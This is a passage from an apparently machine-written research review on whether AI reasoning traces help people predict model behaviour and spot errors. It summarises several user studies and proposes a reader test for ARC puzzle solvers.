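Another option is to change the question. In the arithmetic study, a model seemed to plan ahead because it calculated only the quantities that the question required. But when the researchers asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the model still did some of the calculations for the original question. An ARC version could keep the test stack and change the demonstrations so that only the top object disappears. A solver that still shows the bottom object disappearing partway through is replaying a familiar sequence.

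Comparing TraceViT's mistakes with people's is useful because the milestones it was trained on contain none. If the model and people go through similar wrong grids on the same puzzle, the model can't have copied those grids from the milestones. This check is weaker for solvers trained on ARCTraj, which includes people's failed attempts.

People won't always follow the milestone conventions, which allows another test. Researchers could pick new puzzles where most people paint the finishing touches early and see whether TraceViT still paints them last. If TraceViT matches people only on puzzles where they follow the conventions, it has probably learned the conventions.

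### Can readers predict what a model will do?

These checks all concern the model and don't show whether its steps help anyone. The direct way to find out is to ask people to predict what the model will do. Researchers use the term *simulatability* for how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of each question. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

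Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. They could also mislead, as when one compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and a participant took this as a sign of how the model would judge police officers. No separate group saw only answers in both phases, so even the small gain might partly come from practice.

Hong and Roth also tried replacing the participants with language models, which are cheaper. Explanations improved predictions by about 30 points for their weaker model judge and about 15 for the stronger one, but only 2 for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such judges can bypass the explanations. A language model may predict another model well because the two tend to behave similarly, which wouldn't help a human reader.

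People also have trouble seeing how the steps of a text depend on each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people to read a model's reasoning about easy arithmetic problems and choose which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change a later one. The researchers had found the right answers by deleting each sentence and letting the model continue. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

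In one example, the sentence that shaped the next step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that gave the numbers. This may make the result look slightly worse than it is, because deleting a filler sentence can change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem. The numbers were also still available in the question. Readers could fail this test and still follow the calculation, but the sentence that looks most important isn't always the one that shapes the next step.

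### Can readers spot errors?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a group that saw only the answer. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. The 25 people in each group had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
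|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer with arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the reasoning text made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. It therefore seems to have carried some information, though they call it "persuasive but not informative". It didn't help people catch errors, while the arguments for and against helped a little. With about 200 judgements per group, the gain in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

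People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning text helpful (55.8% correct) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%). When they found the text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers.

The format of the steps may matter more than the amount of structure. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted one error in some of GPT-5's solutions and showed them to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions. With a plan followed by its execution, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet more people preferred the plan format than any other. Each percentage is based on a few dozen responses at most, but the gap in finding errors is large.

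Missing steps may be a more serious problem for puzzle traces than planted errors, though they are harder to study. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people found omissions the hardest errors to detect. Their trust also depended more on whether they agreed with the model's verdict than on whether its reasoning was sound. If a solver's decoded grids skip the step where it applied the wrong rule, readers may well not notice the gap.

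### Readable steps and useful steps

Steps that are easy to read don't necessarily help a model most. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models to answer questions about events in time, using different kinds of reasoning text: DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short correct traces produced by an algorithm from a companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025). R1's long reasoning gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, and the algorithm's traces gave some of the smallest gains.

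A hundred people then rated the texts, 25 for each kind, and their ratings almost reversed the order. On a five-point scale, R1's reasoning scored about 3.4 for readability, while the correct traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9. People also found R1's text much more demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31.

So the most readable steps aren't always the most useful for training. But the study doesn't establish a general trade-off between the two. R1's texts were much longer, which could explain both results, since longer texts give a model more to learn from and a reader more to get through. TraceViT is also weak evidence against a trade-off, because its milestones were chosen to be readable and still raised accuracy once the model had the extra inputs.

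Bhambri and colleagues measured people's opinions of the texts, not their ability to use them. Participants rated the statement "I could anticipate the next steps" but were never asked to predict a step. Given the results on preferred formats and perceived helpfulness, it would be unwise to treat such ratings as evidence that people could anticipate the steps.

### A reader test for ARC

None of these reader studies used ARC puzzles or decoded grids, but researchers could adapt the studies' methods. They would randomly assign people to see either the model's steps and answer or the answer alone, then give everyone the same tasks.

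To test whether readers can predict the next step, researchers would show one group the first few grids and ask for the next one. A second group would see only the input and the final answer and guess that same grid. The score should count only the cells that change, since most cells stay the same.

The researchers would test whether readers can predict errors by stopping some runs halfway and asking whether the final grid will be right. Half of the runs should fail, so that people can't do well just by trusting the model. A comparison group would judge the finished grid without seeing the steps. This group has more information about the result, so a better score from the readers who saw only half the run would be strong evidence that the steps help.

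The changed puzzle is probably the most informative task, but people can do well on it without using the model's steps. If a model solves 90% of puzzles, a person who ignores its steps and solves the puzzles correctly will predict its answer about 90% of the time. The test therefore needs puzzles on which the model's rule and the intended rule give different answers. For example, Gemini's rule for the stack puzzle removes the two smallest objects. On a stack with sizes 2, 5, 6 and 3, it removes the two ends, as the intended rule does. Someone who sees only this answer will probably predict that the model removes the 5 and the 6 from a new stack of 5, 2, 3 and 6, while someone who has read the model's rule should predict the 2 and the 3.

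Decoded grids might not help identify which rule a solver is using. A solver that deletes the 2 and then the 3 from the first stack produces the same grids whether it chooses by size or works from top to bottom. With the stack reversed, choosing by size would remove the bottom object first, which gives an attentive reader a clue. Researchers should include examples with stacks in both orders, because even perfectly readable steps can fit more than one rule.

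A third group should see plausible steps from a different solver that reached the same answer. If these readers are just as confident but predict less well than readers who saw the model's own steps, those steps are informative. If both groups predict equally well, the model's particular steps made no difference to what readers learned.
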